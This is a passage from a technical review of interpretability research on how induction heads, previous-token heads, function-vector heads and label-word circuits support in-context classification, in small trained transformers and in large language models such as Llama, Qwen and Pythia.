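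Singh and colleagues then cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, without changing what the second layer received from them. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, so in the trained model the first layer affected the answer only through the second. This fits the conjecture's third claim, that later layers decide the label, though here the induction heads are in the later layer.

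All eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some extent. The strongest reached 98% accuracy when it was the only head left in its layer. Removing it from the full model lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the other seven could perform the same function. Removing any one of the others made almost no difference.

The connections between the layers overlapped too. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. The strongest induction head could use any of them, and one of them fed at least three induction heads. With only that previous-token head and the strongest induction head active, and the second layer's values left intact, the model was still about 90% accurate.

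The other five first-layer heads served a different function. To distinguish the two functions, Singh and colleagues removed one group of heads at a time and restored either the second layer's attention or its values (the information it copies).

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with second-layer attention restored | Accuracy with second-layer values restored |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
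| Other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads mattered for where the second layer attended, and the other five mattered for what it copied. The early layer therefore joined each label to its item and also changed the labels in a way that the second layer needed in order to copy them correctly.

Singh and colleagues also asked why the circuit takes so long to appear. They divided it into three parts: the first layer's pairing, the second layer's matching, and the copying of the label to the output. Then they fixed some parts at their ideal behaviour from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. When the model had to learn only copying, copying improved smoothly from the first step, and the same was more or less true of matching. When the model had to learn all three parts, the long plateau and sudden jump returned.

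The explanation is that the parts multiply one another and all start small. If three numbers are all 0.1, raising one to 0.2 increases their product by 0.001. If the other two are already 1, the same change increases it by 0.1. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why induction heads appeared late in their model.

The division into parts also explained some delays in learning. When there were more characters to tell apart, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. Adding more labels delayed copying but not matching.

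### The first layer learns last

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out the order in which the parts of the induction circuit form. Their model is about as simple as a model with such a circuit can be, with two attention layers of one head each and a linear output layer. Each head writes its output to new entries of the residual stream, as in the model of Nichani and colleagues. The weights start at zero, the gradients are exact averages over all possible prompts, and the items, labels and positions are random vectors with no preferred direction.

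Muşat and colleagues proved that under these conditions training can change the weights in only 19 ways, however large the model is. So 19 numbers describe the whole model at any point in training. In their experiments only three of these became large: one for the first layer's pairing, one for the second layer's matching and one for the output. They correspond to Reddy's $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $\xi$. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed slightly sooner.

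They then proved that the output number always grows first, the second-layer number next and the first-layer number last. With $N$ examples in the prompt, the output number takes time roughly proportional to $N$ to grow, and the other two take time proportional to $N^2$. For long prompts, doubling the number of examples therefore makes the circuit take about four times as long to form.

The reasons are similar to those in Reddy's account. Before training, the second layer returns an average of everything in the prompt. This average contains a little of the correct label, so the output layer can start to learn from it, but the share shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Once the output layer works, the second layer can lower the loss by attending to the correct label. It can begin to find that label because even an untrained first layer mixes each label with the tokens before it, and an item's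 own label contains more of that item than any other label does. This signal is also weak, and together the two weak signals give the factor $N^2$. Once the second layer and the output layer both work, the first layer gets a strong gradient and quickly learns to attend properly.

The proof assumes that all the vectors are exactly perpendicular and that the query always matches the last example, although the random position vectors prevent the model from using that position as a shortcut. Simulations matched the predicted times. Bietti and colleagues observed the same order with repeated characters.

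### What happens to the pairs when labels stay fixed

Sentiment labels stay the same across texts, and with fixed labels the first layer may stop joining tokens. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave each of 12,800 characters (many of them flipped or rotated versions of others) the same label throughout training. One of the two examples in each prompt always showed the query's character, so the model could either use the examples or memorize the labels.

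The model first formed an induction circuit. With more training, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the preceding item to attending to their own position. The second-layer heads still attended to a label and copied it, but they now chose the label that had been paired with the query character in training, regardless of which image it was next to in the prompt. To distinguish the two methods, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels of the two examples. The model used the swapped labels early in training and its memorized labels later.

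The second layer hardly changed during this switch. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the model with the one from the end of training, the model's behavior barely changed, except in the very earliest versions. A head can therefore keep copying labels in the same way after the layer below stops supplying pairs.

This is evidence against expecting induction circuits in a classifier with fixed labels, at least when single tokens are enough to determine the label. Here the character alone determined the label, so joining it to anything else brought no lasting benefit. In the four reviews from the one-layer example, only the combination of words determines the label, and this experiment does not show whether a model would keep using pairs in such a case. Unlike a sentiment classifier, the model also still needed the prompt. It did barely better than chance when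 neither example had the correct label.

### When the prompt does not contain the answer

Copying can't produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. Suppose a prompt reads "Japan yen India rupee Mexico". The answer is "peso", but if the examples had been "Japan Tokyo India Delhi", it would have been "Mexico City". The model has to infer from the examples whether to name a currency or a capital, and then recall the right one for Mexico.

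Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a network on an artificial version of this problem. There were three tasks, each of which assigned 32 labels to 64 classes of items in its own random way. Every prompt had four examples from one task and then a query, whose class did not have to be among the examples. The network again had two attention layers with one head each and a feed-forward classifier, this time with two layers. It learned in three phases:

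| Phase | Accuracy | Attention in the first layer | Attention in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | From the query to itself | From the query to itself |
| 2 | About 75% | From the query to the labels | From the query to itself |
| 3 | 100% | From each label to its item | From the query to the labels |

In the first phase, the network does not use the examples in the prompt. It has memorized the label that each task gives the query item, and with three tasks its answer is correct about a third of the time.

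In the second phase, the network uses the labels in the prompt but not the items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explain how this helps in a simpler setting with two tasks. Each task assigns a different label to each of $K$ classes, and no class occurs twice in a prompt. The network has learned two candidate labels for the query, one from each task. If one of them appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the other must be correct. With four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. Otherwise, the network has to guess between the two. Its expected accuracy is therefore 79% with eight classes and 56% with 32, and trained networks came very close to these figures.

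The method does not depend on which label goes with which item. When Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the examples, accuracy on the shuffled prompts still rose as the second phase began.

In the third phase, the first layer joins each label to its item, as in an induction circuit. The second layer then attends to the labels in general rather than to one that matches the query. It collects information about the task from all the pairs, and the network combines this with the query item to produce a label that may not appear in the prompt. To test whether the attention patterns caused the gains, Minegishi and colleagues trained networks that could use only the patterns of a single phase. Networks limited to the first or second phase's patterns never exceeded that phase's accuracy, while those limited to the third phase's patterns reached 100% in one jump.

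This last circuit is closer to the conjecture's fourth claim than an induction head is. A model can infer the currency task from "Japan yen", or a favourable review from "not dull", only if it has learned what the combination means. In both cases an early layer has to join the tokens, and a later layer has to use what the model learned about the combination in training. But the head that joins the tokens is a previous-token head, and Minegishi and colleagues distinguish the second-layer head from an induction head because it does not retrieve one matching label.

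Networks with more heads learned more smoothly, but their attention patterns still changed abruptly. In one network with four heads per layer, two heads did not use the examples and the other two developed the circuit of the third phase. A sentiment classifier could therefore form a circuit suddenly even if its accuracy rose smoothly.

### Is there room for a classifier after the induction head?

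The conjecture places induction heads in the earlier layers and classification in the later ones. In the two-layer models that solve the task by copying, the earlier layer does form pairs, but the induction head comes after it and does the classifying itself. This may not contradict the conjecture, which Wu and colleagues made about "deeper attention models with multiple heads". In a two-layer model, only the output can come after the induction head. In a deeper model, the induction head could retrieve information that a later layer uses to classify.

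Reddy's network has a feed-forward classifier after its induction head, but this gives the reply only limited support. When the network uses the examples, the induction head has already selected the label and the classifier only has to recognise it. In the simplest version of the model, Reddy replaced the classifier with a single softmax layer and still reproduced the slow phase and the jump. When the network relies on memory, the classifier has the harder task of sorting hundreds of classes into 32 labels, but it does this from the query item alone, without the induction head.

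Minegishi and colleagues also trained attention-only models with three, four and five layers on their task. All of them reached 100% accuracy, with pairing in the first layer and attention to the labels in the second. The circuit therefore formed in the earliest layers that could hold it, as the conjecture would predict for an induction head. However, the paper reports only accuracy and attention patterns for these models, so we don't know whether the layers above the second contributed anything. They may not have, because two layers are enough for the task.

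In D'Angelo and colleagues' three-layer model, the first two layers determined which earlier token to use, and the selective induction heads formed in the third. The layers kept these roles when the model had to choose among five lags with only one, two or three heads in its middle layer. As in the other tasks, the model needed little more than the right token to produce its answer.

In their 2025 study, Singh and colleagues trained the deepest models in this group, which had 12 layers with feed-forward parts, on prompts with eight labelled examples. Twelve layers are enough for an induction head to feed a later stage, but they measured only the models' answers and did not look for the layers in which heads formed.

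None of these experiments shows an induction head supplying a later classifier with anything other than the answer. A harder task could require that, such as determining whether two of several labeled items in a prompt have the same label. Induction heads could retrieve the two labels, but a later step would have to compare them, because neither label alone gives any information about the answer, just as no single word does in the four reviews.

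## In large language models, which layers match patterns and which settle the label?

Large language models have far more layers than most of the small in-context classifiers, so their later layers could do more with what an induction head retrieves. To test whether they do, researchers have located the heads that match patterns, removed them, and traced how a label gets from the examples in a prompt to the answer.

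### How early are the pattern-matching heads?

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and 6 to 48 layers. A function-vector head's output summarizes the task that the examples in a prompt show, such as "give the opposite".

To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output $a$ with the average $\bar a$. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

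$$S_{FV}=P(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt},\,a:=\bar a)-P(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt})$$

Induction heads were identified by their attention on repeated random tokens. Most of the top 2% were in the early-middle layers, and the top 2% of function-vector heads were slightly deeper.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguished two kinds of copying in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Token heads copy one token at a time, while concept heads copy a whole word made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may read as "w", "ax" and "wing". To find concept heads, they wrote prompts containing random tokens, then a word like "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. They took each head's output at the last repeated token and inserted it into a prompt where "waxwing" had not appeared. If this made "ax" more likely after the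 next token, "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word.

The 16 strongest concept heads in each model were mostly in the mid-early layers. The 16 strongest token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers, although the third strongest in Llama 2 was in layer 11 of 32.

In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) examined a model with compressed attention, a memory-saving design in which all the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from one short shared vector. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12 of 24, while previous-token heads formed mainly in layers 1 to 5. They suggest that the shared vector forces induction heads into the same layer. But they studied only one small model and compared it with ordinary models from other research, so a difference in training could explain the result instead. The induction scores were also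 low, between 0.19 and 0.25 out of 1.

| Study | Layers in the models | How the heads were identified | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Steinhardt | 6 to 48 | Attention on repeated random tokens | Early-middle |
| Feucht and colleagues, concept heads | 32 in the Llama and Pythia models | Effect on a later token of a word | Mid-early |
| Feucht and colleagues, token heads | 32 in the Llama and Pythia models | Effect on the next token | Scattered, often late |
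| S and colleagues | 24 | Attention in short stories | Layer 12 |

"Early" here usually means before the middle of the network or before the function-vector heads, and rarely means the first few layers. The results also depend on how heads are identified, because a head can attend to the right token without much affecting the output. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, and Oskin found that 37 of the 40 copying heads that best forecast the next token were in layers 15–22 and 25–31. The claim that early attention layers learn how tokens depend on one another therefore fits many induction heads in language models, but copying continues almost to the last layer.

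### Removing induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled induction heads in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by their attention on repeated random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages from unrelated text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

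In one task, "Foo" meant that a sequence of four letters alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" meant that the letters were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit and an animal, such as "grape shark", and "Bar" a piece of furniture and a profession, such as "couch soldier". With ten examples in the prompt, the models had the following accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
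|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

In Llama-3-8B, removing about ten heads eliminated most of the model's advantage over guessing on the letter task. The letter task is more relevant to the conjecture than the word task because no single letter distinguishes "X H X H" from a random sequence, whereas either word in "grape shark" identifies the class by itself.

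An induction head could help with the letters by detecting that the third repeats the first, or by finding the right label among the examples. An experiment by Crosbie and Shutova helps separate these possibilities. They kept the heads but blocked part of their attention, so that the heads could still match letters but could no longer look up what had followed earlier colons, line breaks and labels. Blocking the top 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as low as removing them did. The heads therefore seem to have mattered mainly for finding labels. Although the label depends on a combination of letters, it depends on whether they alternate, not on how often a particular combination occurs under each label.

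Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven ordinary language tasks, including SST-2, the film-review sentences from the BERT experiments. They measured how much ten examples improved accuracy compared with none. Removing 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% on a task about recognising subjective sentences, compared with 11.8% when random heads were removed. On the film reviews it reduced the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none.

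In both models, removing induction heads generally lowered accuracy more with ten examples than with none. The case without examples is closer to fixed-label classification, so these experiments are good evidence that induction heads help a model use examples, but much weaker evidence that they help it classify sentiment.

### Removing function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt, by contrast, found that removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads. They tested 12 models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and removed between 1% and 20% of the heads. The difference was greater in larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the effects were similar.

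At first, removing induction heads also lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing random ones. When they instead kept the top induction heads and removed function-vector heads, accuracy still fell substantially.

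This suggests that earlier studies attributed to induction heads some effects that came from heads with both functions. Crosbie and Shutova did not separate the two functions, so this may also explain some of their results. But the direct overlap is small. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads had no heads in common, and in the other five they shared 5–15%.

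The rankings are more closely related than those figures suggest. The top function-vector heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, which corresponds to ranks of about 50 to 100 in a model with 1,024 heads. Removing the top 200 induction heads would also remove many function-vector heads, but removing the top ten would leave a typical one in place. If Llama-3-8B is similar, overlap alone may not explain why losing about ten heads did so much damage, unless a few heads with both functions are especially important.

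The tasks also differed. Crosbie and Shutova mostly used labels that appeared among the examples, so a model could copy the answer. In most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, the model had to recall the answer, such as a translation, an antonym or a country's capital.

Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers and induction heads for their attention to random tokens, so we might expect the function-vector heads to matter more. They reduced this bias by choosing the heads on one set of tasks and testing them on others. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reduced it further by selecting heads whose output differed most from its average behaviour, without using their effect on answers. Adding these differences to another prompt transferred the task about as well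 as using function-vector heads chosen by their effects.

Results also depend on how researchers measure "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues used the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads can therefore make a model worse at using a long text without making it much worse at learning a task from ten examples.

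Feucht and colleagues found evidence that, in translation, concept heads supply the meaning to express and function-vector heads supply the language to express it in. When they copied the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama 2 gave the Chinese translation of the word in the Spanish prompt. When they copied the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English rather than Russian.

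A concept head therefore carries several tokens as a unit that resembles a k-tuple. But Feucht and colleagues found that these heads attend to the last token of a word, where the model has usually already combined the word's tokens. The head moves this combination to another position, and these experiments don't show that it counts how often the combination occurs with each label.

### Do induction heads become function-vector heads?

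Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through eight snapshots of training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that later scored highly for function vectors had first scored highly for induction. As training continued, their induction scores fell and their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

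Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model develop the more useful function-vector mechanism. Accuracy on tasks with examples started to rise when induction heads appeared and continued to improve as function-vector scores increased. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, one head may perform both functions, and its induction score may fall because it divides its attention between them. They consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still lowered accuracy.

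Other models show a similar but less regular pattern. Feucht and colleagues found that some concept heads in OLMo-2-7B started as token heads, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Adler and colleagues found that until about the time induction began in Pythia models, they could replace every attention head with its average behaviour without increasing the model's loss on real text. After that, the replacement made predictions worse, so the heads had started to contribute something specific to each text.

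Researchers could test whether induction is a necessary step by preventing induction heads from forming during training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports two ways to do this in small models trained on ordinary text. No induction heads formed when the models saw at most 16 tokens at a time, or when only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens.

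The second method would test the conjecture better because the model could still read whole reviews. Researchers could train one model on passages with few repeated pairs and another on ordinary passages, then fine-tune both to classify sentiment. If both handled phrases such as "not dull" equally well, induction heads would be unnecessary for this kind of classification. Aoyama and colleagues showed what prevents the heads from forming, but they measured attention, copying and recall of repeated tokens rather than how well a model classifies without those heads.

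### What label words store

*Label Words are Anchors* (Lean Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that when a model classifies text from examples, shallow layers gather information about each example at its label word, and deep layers use the information gathered there to label the new text. According to Crosbie and Shutova, the researchers stopped label words from attending to the preceding example in shallow layers, and showed that label words collect information early in the computation.

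*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) tests a more detailed version of this account on Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using six classification tasks, including film reviews. It finds that the token just before the label, often a colon, represents the example better than the label word does. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, this representation develops over about the first 28 layers. Some attention heads then copy it to the label word, and induction heads use the combined information to find the labels of similar examples.

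The copying heads seem to work whether or not the label is correct. When researchers replaced a correct label with a wrong one, about as many heads attended from the label word to the colon. Even a simple classifier that chose the label with the nearest average vector was quite accurate at the colon. The model had therefore encoded much of the information needed to classify a text before an induction head searched for a label.

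Information that researchers can read from a model's vectors may still have no role in its answer. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) gives an example with texts about moving objects between boxes. The model stored information at the words describing each move, but rarely retrieved it from there. It used those words mainly to locate information elsewhere.

Gao and Gao therefore tested the label-word account by intervening on models at each step. They used Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and measured the logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other label's. A value of 2 means that the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

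Their experiments separate information at a label word about the label itself, such as "foo", from information about the class of the sentence before it, such as "pleasant". When they swapped the labels throughout a prompt for Qwen3-4B, the attention values at the label words in layers 21–29 carried 86% of the effect on the answer. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, most of the effect came through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the score by only 0.08, so the effect depended on the sentence's class rather than its wording.

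In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the process has several stages that partly overlap:

| Layers | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | Detect labels that occur more than once |
| 10–23 | Write the class of each example at its label word |
| 22–23 | Work out the class of the new sentence |
| 21–29 | Find labels with a matching class and copy them |
| 30–35 | Help turn the retrieved label into an answer |

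The reader heads in layers 21–29 work like induction heads that match a class instead of a token. Removing 20 of these readers lowered the score by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. When Gao and Gao copied the outputs of 20 readers from a prompt with the opposite classes, this transferred about 60% of the change in the answer.

This supports a division in which middle layers store the class of each example and later layers use it to choose a label. But the induction-like heads are in the later layers, as they were in the two-layer classifiers. The heads that write the class at the label word act like previous-token heads, except that they summarise a whole sentence.

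The usual search for induction heads may also miss some of the heads that matter here. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads with the highest induction scores on random tokens inhibited the readers, and removing them raised the score by about 1. Crosbie and Shutova found otherwise in the larger Llama-3-8B, so heads with high induction scores may not always have the same role in classification.

### Writing the key and reading the answer

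Another experiment shows the link between writing and reading more directly, though the task is to retrieve a word rather than a class. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid language models, in which most layers attend to nearby tokens or keep a running summary and the rest attend to the whole text.

If a text contains "Anna Oslo" and later "Anna", the model can predict "Oslo". In the released model Qwen3.5-4B, layer 18 adds information about "Anna" at the position of "Oslo", and layer 19 uses it to find and copy "Oslo". Cheng and colleagues disrupted this information, which reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 1.44. They then restored only the affected key in layer 19, which recovered 1.42, or about 98% of the loss. Restoring the value or the query recovered much less.

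The key can also contain more than one preceding token. In "Anna chose Oslo and Ben chose Rome", the word "chose" comes before both cities, so the key must also include the name to distinguish them. Cheng and colleagues found that earlier words can enter the key and help the model choose between the cities. Here an early layer does combine tokens for a later one, but the later layer uses the combination to find a position in the text, and the answer is whatever appears there.

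A model can also retrieve information without this circuit. Cheng and colleagues found that some small hybrid models recalled information accurately with little sign that local layers were adding the preceding token to the key. The models relied on their running summary instead. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports that in four of seven hybrid models, retrieval could continue after the last attention layer, and the reading step worked well for place names but hardly at all for room numbers. The division into writing and reading is common, but it does not always occur in the same layers or use the same components.

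### What happens after the label is found

In Gao and Gao's experiments on Qwen3-4B, the readers retrieve the label, but later heads contribute most of the direct increase in its probability. On prompts with 12 examples, the average score was 0.68. Attention in layers 30–35 contributed 0.66 directly, while layers 21–29 contributed 0.14. Other components had small negative effects overall.

Gao and Gao traced where the readers' information went by changing the readers' outputs while keeping the inputs to some later components fixed. Between a quarter and a third of the effect passed through late attention heads, about 40% passed through late feed-forward layers, and the remaining third reached the output directly. In Llama-3.2-3B, fixing those inputs did not reduce the effect, so the extra stage was not necessary in that model.

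Even in Qwen3-4B, the later stage mostly seems to pass on a label the readers have already selected. The late layers can strengthen or weaken a label, but the experiment does not show that they compute a new class from several retrieved facts, let alone from the statistics of tuples.

The readers also can't use a class until other parts of the model have worked it out from the text and represented it. The model failed on some rules, such as labeling words by their third letter, however many examples the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao manually inserted the missing class information at the label words, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%.

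### When the labels already have meanings

Labels such as "animal" and "food" give a model two sources of information, the examples and what the words themselves mean. To separate these, Gao and Gao exchanged the labels in every example, so that sentences about animals had the label "food" and the reverse. Let $R$ be the part of the score that follows the examples, and $P$ the part that follows the meanings of the labels. Then

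$$\text{score with normal labels}=R+P,\qquad \text{score with exchanged labels}=R-P$$

For Qwen3-4B, the two scores were 5.40 and 0.35, so $R$ was about 2.87 and $P$ about 2.52. The meanings of the words therefore had almost as much influence as the examples.

The part that follows the examples depends on the circuit of writers and readers, although extra readers take part when the labels are words. The part that follows word meanings comes mostly from outside this circuit. When Gao and Gao removed feed-forward layers outside the circuit, the score fell by 3.8 with word labels but by only 1.1 with arbitrary symbols. These layers also help the model process the sentences, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of word meanings. Still, a sentiment classifier depends on associations learned in training, which do not seem to rely on an induction-like lookup in these models.

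All of these language models were trained to predict the next token, so a model trained only to label reviews may not develop the same circuit. The results also don't show how the language models determine a sentence's class. Gao and Gao found that a single direction in the residual stream at a label word was enough to distinguish the two classes. For "The soup was cold and the waiter rude", the model could arrive at that direction by adding up evidence from "cold" and "rude", or by using the combinations "soup … cold" and "waiter … rude". The difference matters because cold is bad in a soup but good in a beer. Once the model has reduced the sentence to one class, the readers retrieve the same label either way, so an experiment on the readers cannot show whether the model used the statistics of single tokens or of tuples.
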